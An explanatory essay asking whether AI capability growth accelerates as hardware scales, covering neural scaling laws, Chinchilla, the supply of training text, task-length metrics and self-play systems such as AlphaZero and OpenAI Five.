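# Does capability growth accelerate in AI systems that learn with little human input as hardware scales?

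## The claim, and what counts as acceleration

A machine learning system learns from data or practice instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For a long time this still took a lot of human labour, because people had to label the examples one by one. Newer methods take much less. A language model learns from unlabelled text, and a Go program can learn by playing against itself.

Some forecasters argue that if an AI system needs little human input, hardware is its main constraint, so its abilities should grow as fast as hardware does. They reason that people are slow, costly and hard to multiply, while hardware gets cheaper every year. Abilities might grow even faster if the system became capable enough to help build its successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. The best-known related idea is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

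The argument depends on the phrases "needs little from people" and "grow as fast as hardware", which are both vaguer than they look. They need precise definitions before any evidence can count for or against the argument.

### How the systems learn

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. Most current systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a network means giving it an input, comparing its output with a target, adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeating these steps many millions of times. A bigger network or a longer training run uses more compute.

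Better algorithms reach the same result with less computation, so forecasters often combine them with hardware growth in a measure called effective compute. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth factors: about 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year, warning that every factor is uncertain. Only the factor of 1.5 comes from cheaper computation. The rest comes from people deciding to spend more and researchers finding better methods, so the hardware scaling in the claim also involves a good deal of human effort.

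In self-supervised learning, the training data already contain the correct answers, so nobody has to add labels. A developer hides the next word in a text and trains the network to predict it.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a reward, a number that rates the outcome. Training then makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. When an automatic check supplies the reward, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For example, a program might compare a language model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution.

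Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponent is a copy of the learner. The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Its network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A tree search uses these to explore continuations and choose a better move than the network alone would. The program plays both sides of a whole game this way, and the rules score the end as a win, a draw or a loss. Training moves the network's move probabilities towards those of the search and its estimate towards the actual result, and the next game uses the improved network. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program at the time, after four hours of training, with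 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. Results like this made it seem that hardware was the only limit.

### Three questions in one

"Capability growth accelerates" can mean at least three things. It can mean that each extra unit of compute adds more ability than the last, regardless of how long that takes. It can mean that ability grows exponentially over time, by the same percentage every year. Or it can mean that the yearly percentage itself rises.

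Whether returns to compute diminish or increase does not determine whether growth accelerates. Suppose ability follows a power law in compute, $A = C^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha = 0.5$. Returns then diminish, since four times the compute gives only twice the ability. If compute grows tenfold a year, ability grows by a factor of $10^{0.5}$, about 3.2, each year. This growth is exponential, but it is not accelerating, because the yearly factor is constant. If $\alpha = 1.5$ instead, returns increase and ability grows about 32-fold a year, but the yearly factor is still constant. Growth accelerates only if effective compute grows at a rising rate or the relation between compute and ability improves over time.

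If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to a system's score, exponential growth in compute raises the score only linearly. Genewein and colleagues write that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in ability, exponential growth, or something in between. They single out recursive self-improvement as the factor that could make growth faster than exponential.

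Here is how the three kinds of growth look from the same starting point of 1:

| Year | Linear: adds 1 a year | Exponential: doubles every year | Faster than exponential: each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 96 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | about 2,750 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | about 3.8 million |

In the last column the doublings take 1 year, 0.9 years, 0.81 years and so on. These times sum to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. After $t$ years the quantity is $(1 - t/10)^{-6.58}$, which grows without bound as $t$ approaches 10. This is hyperbolic growth, and the point where it becomes infinite is the "singularity" in the mathematical sense. No physical process reaches that point, and Genewein and colleagues note that friction normally bends such curves into an S-shape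 long before it. The top of the table matters more for reading real data. After two years the exponential column is at 4 and the faster one is at 4.3, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide, so the two are hard to distinguish from a short record.

The 10% figure comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimated when AI would do all the coding at a leading AI company. It did so by extrapolating the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. The forecast assumed the shrinking doubling times and did not measure them. Lifland gave them a 45% chance, with 45% for constant doubling times and 10% for lengthening ones; Jurkovic gave 40%, 50% and 10%. Some evidence supported the assumption, as the evaluation group METR had found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024–2025 and about 7 months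 for 2019–2025, though from few data points. For people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks also seems smaller than the step from one day to two. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with its *AI Futures Model*, which put full coding automation some three to five years later.

### The answer depends on the scale

All of this assumes that ability comes in units, and mostly it doesn't. Chess has one of the better attempts. The Elo system gives each player a rating such that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. With a lead of $d$ points, a player's expected score per game is

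$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

where a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, and another 400 points multiply the odds by ten again. Take a player who starts level with some fixed opponent and then gains exactly 100 points every year:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds against the fixed opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
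| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

In Elo the player improves at a steady pace. In odds the improvement is exponential. In points scored per game it has all but stopped by year eight. The games are the same in every column. (Real chess is messier: Silver and colleagues remark that the many draws between strong players compress the Elo scale.)

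Whether extra compute brings diminishing returns also depends on the scale used to measure performance. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on two board games, Connect Four and Pentago. Until the agents came close to perfect play, the best Elo rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Elo is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of playing strength, so strength grew as a power of compute. The exponent was 0.55 in both games, so ten times the compute gave about 3.5 times the strength, or 220 more Elo points. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, had found a steeper line for the game Hex, about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, and Neumann and Gros derive an exponent of roughly 1.3 from his data. They do not know why the games differ, but the design of the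 networks may be part of the reason.

On the Elo scale, each additional unit of compute adds less than the last in all three games. On the strength scale, this is still true of Connect Four and Pentago, where the exponent is below 1, but in Hex, where the exponent is above 1, each additional unit adds more than the last. The same set of Hex matches can therefore show either diminishing or increasing returns to hardware, depending on the scale.

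A language model's test score can also flatten while the length of the tasks it can finish keeps doubling. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that gets each step of a task right with probability $p$ and fails the task if it makes one mistake. The longest task it finishes at success rate $s$ then has about $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps. For a success rate of one half, step accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96% correspond to tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. The gains in accuracy shrink from 21 percentage points to 4 while the task length doubles each time. This arithmetic is an illustration, because the formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout a task and that the model never repairs an error. In the paper's experiments, the first assumption failed. Accuracy per step dropped as the task went on, partly because models err more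 often when the preceding text contains their own earlier errors. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect of earlier errors.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two measures of capability through a hypothetical pair of software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and cares how often it is correct at each check. That rate cannot exceed 100%, so in the long run better models make less and less difference to her. The other wants to hand over the longest task he can at a tolerable error rate. Task length has no upper limit, so he keeps noticing every improvement. Neither engineer is mistaken. The paper concludes that choosing a metric implies a view about how capability matters, and that the choice needs its own defence.

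Accelerating growth has to mean growth whose rate rises over time on a scale chosen before seeing the data. A suitable change of units can turn any smoothly rising curve into a straight line, an exponential or something steeper, so someone who picks the units afterwards can always find acceleration. Steady exponential growth in strength does not qualify. On a logarithmic scale such as Elo, it appears as a straight line over time, and only a line that bends upwards means that strength is growing at a rising rate.

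### What people still supply

"Little human input" usually means that nobody labels examples or demonstrates the right answer. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, claims to use no human data, guidance, or knowledge of Go beyond the rules. Those rules provide a lot. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) list what the program received: the legal moves in every position, the conditions that end a game, and a scoring method. With these, it could simulate any game exactly and score the result without error. People also designed the network and the search, but they did not have to redo most of that work for each game, because AlphaZero used nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go.

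The claim about hardware depends less on the total amount of human input than on whether that input has to grow with compute. The same rules of Go work for one game or a billion. But larger models need more human-written text, and Genewein and colleagues describe a "data wall" where models outgrow the supply of new, high-quality material. Automatic checks can also require more human input, because strong optimisation saturates a benchmark or exploits its flaws, and then somebody has to build a harder one.

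Across the four processes that the claim could refer to, the division of labour is roughly as follows.

| Input | Self-supervised training | Self-play | Language models trained on their own output | AI systems that do AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | People choose prediction as the task | People choose the game; the aim is to win | People choose which skills to train | People set the research priorities |
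| Data | People write the texts; developers collect and filter them | The system generates its own games | People supply the original texts and most problems; the model generates the attempts | People supply papers, code and data; AI systems add some |
| Rules | None for any particular subject | People supply a complete set | Complete in mathematics and programming, missing in most other fields | No complete set exists |
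| Automatic check | The hidden word | The score at the end of the game | Answer keys and software tests, which people mostly build | Benchmarks for some of the work; people judge the rest |
| Design | People choose the network and the training method | People choose the network, the search and the settings | People choose the model and the training method | AI systems write a growing share of the code; people direct and review |
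| Choice of experiments | People | People | People | People, with a growing part for AI systems |

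## What more hardware buys in self-supervised training

Developers make a large language model mostly by self-supervised training on text, a stage called pretraining. They first split the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The network reads a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. The training program then looks up which token really follows and calculates the error, or loss:

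$$\text{loss} = -\ln(\text{probability of the actual next token})$$

Suppose the text reads "The capital of Norway is Oslo". A network that gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 on that word, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The program then adjusts the parameters (also called weights) to lower the loss and moves on to the next stretch of text.

The average loss can't reach zero. "She opened the" might continue with "door", "letter" or "window", and no amount of training reveals which one the writer had in mind.

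Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a simple estimate of the compute needed for training. Predicting one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. A network with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens therefore needs about $C = 6ND$ FLOP. More hardware makes it possible to train a larger network, use more text, or both.

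The text used in self-supervised training needs no labels, but it still involves human input, because people wrote it and usually people selected it too. Kaplan and colleagues trained on web pages linked from the forum Reddit, and kept only links with a score of at least 3 from users' votes, as a rough sign that people found the pages worth reading. That left 20.3 million documents with about 16 billion words. The writers and voters did this work for their own reasons, so it cost the researchers almost nothing.

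### The scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power law in each of the three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding it back:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \quad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}, \quad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

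The constants $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ depend on details such as how the developer splits text into tokens. The exponents determine how quickly loss falls with scale, and they are small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} = 0.89$, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute ($2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$).

| Compute | Loss, as a share of the starting loss | Fall per added unit of compute, in percentage points |
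|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – |
| 10 | 89.1% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 79.4% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 70.8% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 63.1% | 0.0009 |

The returns diminish steeply, but the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence to the fact that it holds over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers predict the loss of a very expensive model from small, cheap ones.

Developers also needed the law to work out how to divide compute between a larger network and more text, and the first recommendation was wrong. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a network 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that network size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attribute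 much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the network get smaller during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and because the compute was equal, the whole gain came from a research decision about how to use it.

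Their formula for the loss has three parts:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms are the penalties for a finite network and for finite training data. Hoffmann and colleagues put $E$ at 1.69, $\alpha$ at 0.34 and $\beta$ at 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and could not reproduce that fit. The original team confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had added to the error. The published values implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected values, which imply about 20, are $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. The practical advice has held up better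 than the original fitted values. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ roughly equal, which keeps the best ratio of text to parameters nearly constant at any budget.

With the corrected values, Chinchilla's loss comes to

$$1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08 \approx 1.97$$

after rounding. Of that loss, 1.82 is out of reach. An infinitely large network with infinite text would lower the total by 8%, so on this formula no amount of compute halves it. The "million times" of the earlier law came from leaving out the floor. What compute does reduce is the excess above the floor, which falls as $C^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta) \approx 0.18$. Ten times the compute removes about a third of it.

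### What newer work has changed

The rate at which loss falls as training compute grows has barely changed in six years. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects compute exponents, which measure this rate, from eleven studies. Most of the fits that assume no floor on the loss give exponents between 0.043 and 0.056, across different datasets, network designs and laboratories. The highest, 0.067, comes from a chart OpenAI published for GPT-4.

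That paper's own experiments suggest that 0.05 may be an average of two phases. A better fit has an exponent of about 0.115 for small training runs and 0.032 for large ones. With an exponent of 0.032, ten times the compute would cut the loss by only 7%. But the largest model in these experiments had 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so the lower exponent is weak evidence about them.

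A floor in the data, meaning a minimum loss that the data itself sets, would produce much the same bend. With a floor, the total loss should follow a curve on logarithmic axes, even though many papers draw a straight line through it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits six Pythia models with and without a floor, and the exponent changes by nearly a factor of two. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the power law as the middle of three stages. With very little data, the error stays at the level of guessing. With more data, it falls steadily, and finally it levels off at the floor.

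These formulas are unreliable for exact predictions far outside the fitted range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and tested it on larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. The formula is more useful for deciding how to split compute between model size and training data than for forecasting the resulting loss.

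Better algorithms have mostly not made the curve steeper, although in principle they could make each tenfold increase in compute yield a larger gain than the one before. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) reports that, in recent studies, most proposed techniques shift the error without changing the exponent. In a typical example, a newer family of optimisers, the procedures that adjust the parameters, reaches the same loss with 1.3 to 1.4 times less compute, and the reduction is about the same for small and large models. An improvement like that is equivalent to a one-off increase in hardware. A steady series of such improvements raises effective compute at a steady rate, but it doesn't change the gain from the next tenfold increase.

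### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

Users of language models have seen fast progress, even though the loss falls by only a few per cent. Part of the reason is that the loss is an average over every word, including words nobody could guess, so it is a poor measure of any particular skill. Whether particular abilities appear suddenly at some level of compute is a separate question.

The task-length formula of Sinha and colleagues, which is $H = \ln 0.5 / \ln p$ for a success rate of one half, supplies another part. At high accuracies per step ($p$) its effect is large:

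| Accuracy per step | Errors per 10,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7 |
| 99% | 100 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a short test, but it lets a system complete tasks about ten times as long with a 50% success rate. At high accuracy, that task length in steps is about $0.69$ divided by the error rate per step.

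The formula doesn't explain why the error rate should fall that fast. If errors per step fell only as quickly as the excess loss, which drops by a third with each tenfold increase in compute, the same increase would make the tasks a system can complete just 1.5 times as long. For long tasks, the error rate must fall much more steeply than the loss curve alone suggests.

The experiments that contradicted the formula's assumption of constant accuracy used a very simple task. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, the best of the open models they tested this way, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. With a constant accuracy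 of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

The researchers planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers to separate the effect of those errors from that of a long text. With an error-free record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but they did worse the more errors the record held. Greater size solved the problem with long texts but not the one with earlier errors. Reasoning helped with the latter, as did removing the earlier answers from view.

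The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so it can be too pessimistic when they cluster. Suppose a model averages 99% accuracy per step. If every step carries the same 1% risk of error, the model completes 69 steps half the time. But if it misunderstands one kind of task, which makes up one task in a hundred, and fails at every step of those tasks but makes no errors in the others, its average accuracy is still 99% and it finishes 99 tasks in a hundred, however long they are. Real work falls somewhere between these cases, so average accuracy alone isn't enough to calculate how long a task the model can complete.

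The formula leaves out error correction, which matters at least as much. A model that errs in 1% of its steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%. This lengthens its tasks from 69 steps to 693, though it errs just as often. The addition task counts any slip as a failure, but a programmer who runs tests can undo most mistakes. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary, but not sufficient, for long real-world work.

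Their results also suggest that pretraining does not explain all of the improvement. When a model had to do many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four without reasoning first, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, did over 100. The best model of 2025 in that test, GPT-5 with reasoning, did 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. Under the formula, that fivefold gap corresponds to error rates of about 0.01% and 0.05% per step. Larger networks did last longer in the turn-by-turn test, with no sign of diminishing returns, but the researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per model family.

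### From returns to growth over time

Progress can stay steady despite diminishing returns to compute if compute grows fast enough, and lately it has. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At the central estimate, compute doubles every 5.2 months.

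If excess loss follows a power law in compute and compute grows by a factor $g$ every year, the excess loss changes by a constant factor of $g^{-\gamma}$ a year. With $g = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.18$, that factor is 0.75, so the excess loss shrinks by a quarter every year and halves about every 2.4 years. Similarly, if the error rate per step falls in proportion to compute raised to the power $-\delta$, the length of tasks the system can complete grows by a factor of $g^{\delta}$ a year. A large $\delta$ makes that growth fast, but the factor doesn't rise from year to year.

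METR found that time horizons doubled every seven months over the long run. For task length to grow that fast, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.74, roughly four times the exponent of the excess loss. The comparison is loose, since METR counts hours of human work and the formula counts steps. Something besides falling prediction error must account for the difference, such as training in reasoning, better repair of mistakes, or tools.

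Pretraining would produce acceleration only if the exponent increased or compute grew at a faster rate. The evidence so far is against an increase in the exponent, and the hardware figures suggest that compute growth will slow. Cheaper computation accounts for a factor of only about 1.5 a year in the fivefold growth of compute. The rest comes from spending. The cost of training the leading models rises 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and companies can't keep that up for long.

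Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and the leading developers would reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and excess loss would fall by 20% a year instead of 25%. Developers can avoid this slowdown by using more chips for each run, if they can get them.

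Rapid growth in computing power may become harder to sustain. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest developers have grown faster than this by taking a bigger share of the supply. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI argues that once the top companies hold most of the world's supply, their growth will depend on total production. If their computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the excess loss would shrink by only 15% a year.

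Growth in pretraining compute has already paused once. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that each new GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times the pretraining compute of its predecessor. OpenAI then released the very large GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to widespread disappointment, and GPT-5 that summer used less than the $10^{27}$ FLOP that the pattern called for. This doesn't refute the scaling laws, which predict loss rather than customer satisfaction. The pause didn't last. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum analysis based on guesses about unpublished training runs, puts the largest models of 2026 at about $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP and projects $2 \times 10^{28}$ by 2028.

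### The supply of human text

Text is the human input that has to grow with compute. If the network and the text grow by the same factor, the amount of text rises with the square root of compute, so five times the compute requires about 2.2 times the text. Observed growth has been close to that. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues found in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, updated 2024) that the datasets for language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010.

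The supply of web text grows far more slowly. The researchers expect it to grow by at most 10% a year, since neither the number of internet users nor the amount each one writes is rising quickly. They estimate the stock at roughly 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion, from the size of Google's index, which holds about 250 billion web pages with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each.

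Only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, but training on the same text several times can make the stock worth up to five times its size. Adjusting the raw stock for both gives an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's summary of the study gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, about a thirtieth of the whole stock. If they grow 2.4-fold a year, they will match the stock in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues therefore estimate that a single model would use the whole stock in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032, and that training it would take about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. The date would come sooner if developers overtrained their models, which means training a small network on more text than the formula recommends because small networks are cheaper to run.

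The uncertainty about the stock of text, from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, shifts the forecast by only about two and a half years, because demand grows tenfold in that time. The forecast depends more on the assumption that demand keeps growing at its past rate. In the forum analysis of model sizes, the shortage comes somewhat earlier. There is enough text for the models of 2026, but those of 2028 are projected to need 4.5 times as much text as is available.

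The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how excess loss changes as compute increases. The starting point, set at 100%, is the excess loss of a network that has used 300 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. In the middle column, the text grows along with the network. In the right-hand column, the text stays at 300 trillion tokens and all the new compute goes into a larger network.

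| Added compute | Excess loss if text keeps pace | Excess loss if text stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| 10 times | 66% | 70% |
| 100 times | 44% | 57% |
| 1,000 times | 29% | 51% |
| no limit | 0% | 46% |

Fixing the amount of text makes little difference over the first tenfold increase in hardware. After that, each further tenfold increase with fixed text removes a smaller share of the excess than the last. Steady growth would therefore slow down, even if hardware kept growing at the same rate. The exact percentages are not very reliable, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their models on at most 500 billion tokens, but any formula with a separate penalty for limited text gives the same pattern of diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues also found diminishing returns in their experiments when they held either the text or the network fixed and increased only the other.

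Developers have some ways around the limit. In an experiment cited by Villalobos and colleagues, repeating text and adding computer code could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. Models can also write new training text, though its value depends on how well someone can check it. Developers can also use pictures and video, which Villalobos and colleagues count as equivalent to about 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens, respectively. If all those tokens were as useful as good text, which is optimistic, they would multiply the effective stock by 6.5. If demand kept growing at its past rate, that increase would last a little over two years.

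## Systems that learn by playing against themselves

A program that learns by self-play needs no human examples and can't run out of training data, because it makes more with every game. If hardware alone can make abilities grow at an increasing rate, this should be easiest to see in games.

### How the training loop works

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, starts with random parameters, so its first games are nonsense. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes the cycle that follows:

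1. The program plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play. They favour moves that the network considers likely, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves they have seldom tried. The program then picks its move according to how many simulations went through it.
2. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to those counts, and its estimate of the result closer to what actually happened.
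3. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next batch of games.

The loop works because the search corrects some of the network's mistakes by looking ahead. After 40 days of training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. Under the Elo formula, that gap implies odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the network with search. Training passes part of this advantage on to the network, which makes the next search stronger.

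In self-play, the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner because they are the same program. A player learns little from the result of a game against a much stronger or weaker opponent, because the result would be the same whatever moves it made. Against a copy of itself, the program wins about half the time at every skill level, and the result still depends on the quality of its moves.

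Human examples can hold a learner back. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as the self-taught AlphaGo Zero's on expert games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

Better games make a better player, which makes better games. This feedback doesn't necessarily accelerate the gains, because a more skilled player doesn't make the computer any faster. Within a run, the network stays the same size and every move takes the same number of simulations, so the program produces games at roughly the same rate on the last day as on the first. The training method doesn't improve either, because people wrote it in advance.

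### The claim in its original form

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) makes an early and very direct version of the claim about hardware, that self-play can take a system from far below human level to superhuman "given sufficient compute". Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams fight over a map, and OpenAI's first bot played a one-against-one version. In the table below, the dates are from 2017, and the last column gives the share of human players rated below the opponent.

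| Date | Result | Players rated below the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | A tester rated 1,500 says he is improving faster than the bot | 15% |
| Early June | The bot beats a tester rated 1,500 | 15% |
| 30 June | It wins most games against a tester rated 3,000 | 58% |
| 8 July | It barely wins its first game against a semi-professional rated 7,500 | 99.99% |
| 7 August | It beats professionals rated 8,500 and 8,900 | over 99.99% |
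| 9 August | It beats a top player rated 10,000 by ten games to nil | over 99.99% |

OpenAI also published a chart of the bot's rating over time, which is close to a straight line. The rating system, TrueSkill, resembles Elo, so OpenAI concluded that the bot had improved exponentially. This growth was fast, but the chart shows no sign that the exponential rate was rising.

The chart doesn't isolate the effect of hardware either. OpenAI credits the bot's improvement to new features, better algorithms and larger scale, but doesn't say how much each contributed. People also adjusted the bot's training between matches. On 7 August a professional player called Pajkatt beat the bot by buying an unusual item, a magic wand, early in the game. The bot had never practised against it, so the team added the item to the list of purchases allowed in training.

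The full game, with five players a side, gives more direct evidence that compute matters. Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had thought that such long games would need fundamentally new methods, but OpenAI found that an existing algorithm made substantial progress at sufficient scale. According to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), training ran on 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics chips, and each bot played about 180 years' worth of games a day. Irpan (2018) noted in a blog post that the skill curves had not yet plateaued, and gave the system, OpenAI Five, about a 50% chance of beating a professional team that August.

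OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2, lost to professional players in August 2018 and beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI attributes the improvement to eight times as much training compute. Most of the increase came from training for ten months instead of one and a half. In that time the system accumulated about 45,000 years of play, up from 10,000. Its skill clearly increased with more compute, but results against different opponents aren't enough to determine how much skill each unit of compute added, or whether that amount was rising.

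### Why the learning curves flatten

DeepMind's Go and chess programs are better documented. AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat it 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a network with twice as many layers for 40 days, on 29 million games. Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* gives ratings of more than 4,000 for the short run and almost 5,200 for the long one. So the program went from random play to more than 4,000 points in three days, but a run 13 times as long with a larger network ended less than 1,200 points higher.

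AlphaZero's learning curves have the same shape. Silver and colleagues report that it overtook Stockfish after 4 of 9 hours of training in chess, the champion program Elmo after less than 2 of 12 hours in shogi, and AlphaGo Lee after 8 of 34 hours in Go. AlphaGo Lee was by then no longer the strongest Go program. In a chess match after training, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. That score corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points, although more than half of the training came after AlphaZero had caught up with Stockfish. The comparison is rough, because the match allowed more thinking time than the test games during training, and draws compress the Elo scale.

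Part of the flattening comes from plotting a logarithmic law against time. On fixed hardware, total compute grows in proportion to the hours of training. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of Elo points, the program gains as much between hours 10 and 100 as between hours 1 and 10, so the curve flattens even when training is working properly.

The rest comes from the limits of a single network. Jones found that each training run in Hex followed an S-shaped curve up to a plateau. A larger network may keep improving past that point, so as compute grows, the best strategy is to keep switching to larger networks and stop training each one well before it levels off. Neumann and Gros suggest that DeepMind did the opposite with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. They point to the long stretches of little improvement at the end of the training curves, and estimate that the networks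 may have been up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them. That estimate extrapolates from much simpler games and a different type of network, and Neumann and Gros leave open whether it applies to Go. Still, a flat curve from one run is poor evidence that more hardware would not have helped.

### What ten times the compute buys

A fair test has to compare the best program at each level of compute, whatever its size. Jones did this with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Researchers can make the game harder by enlarging the board.

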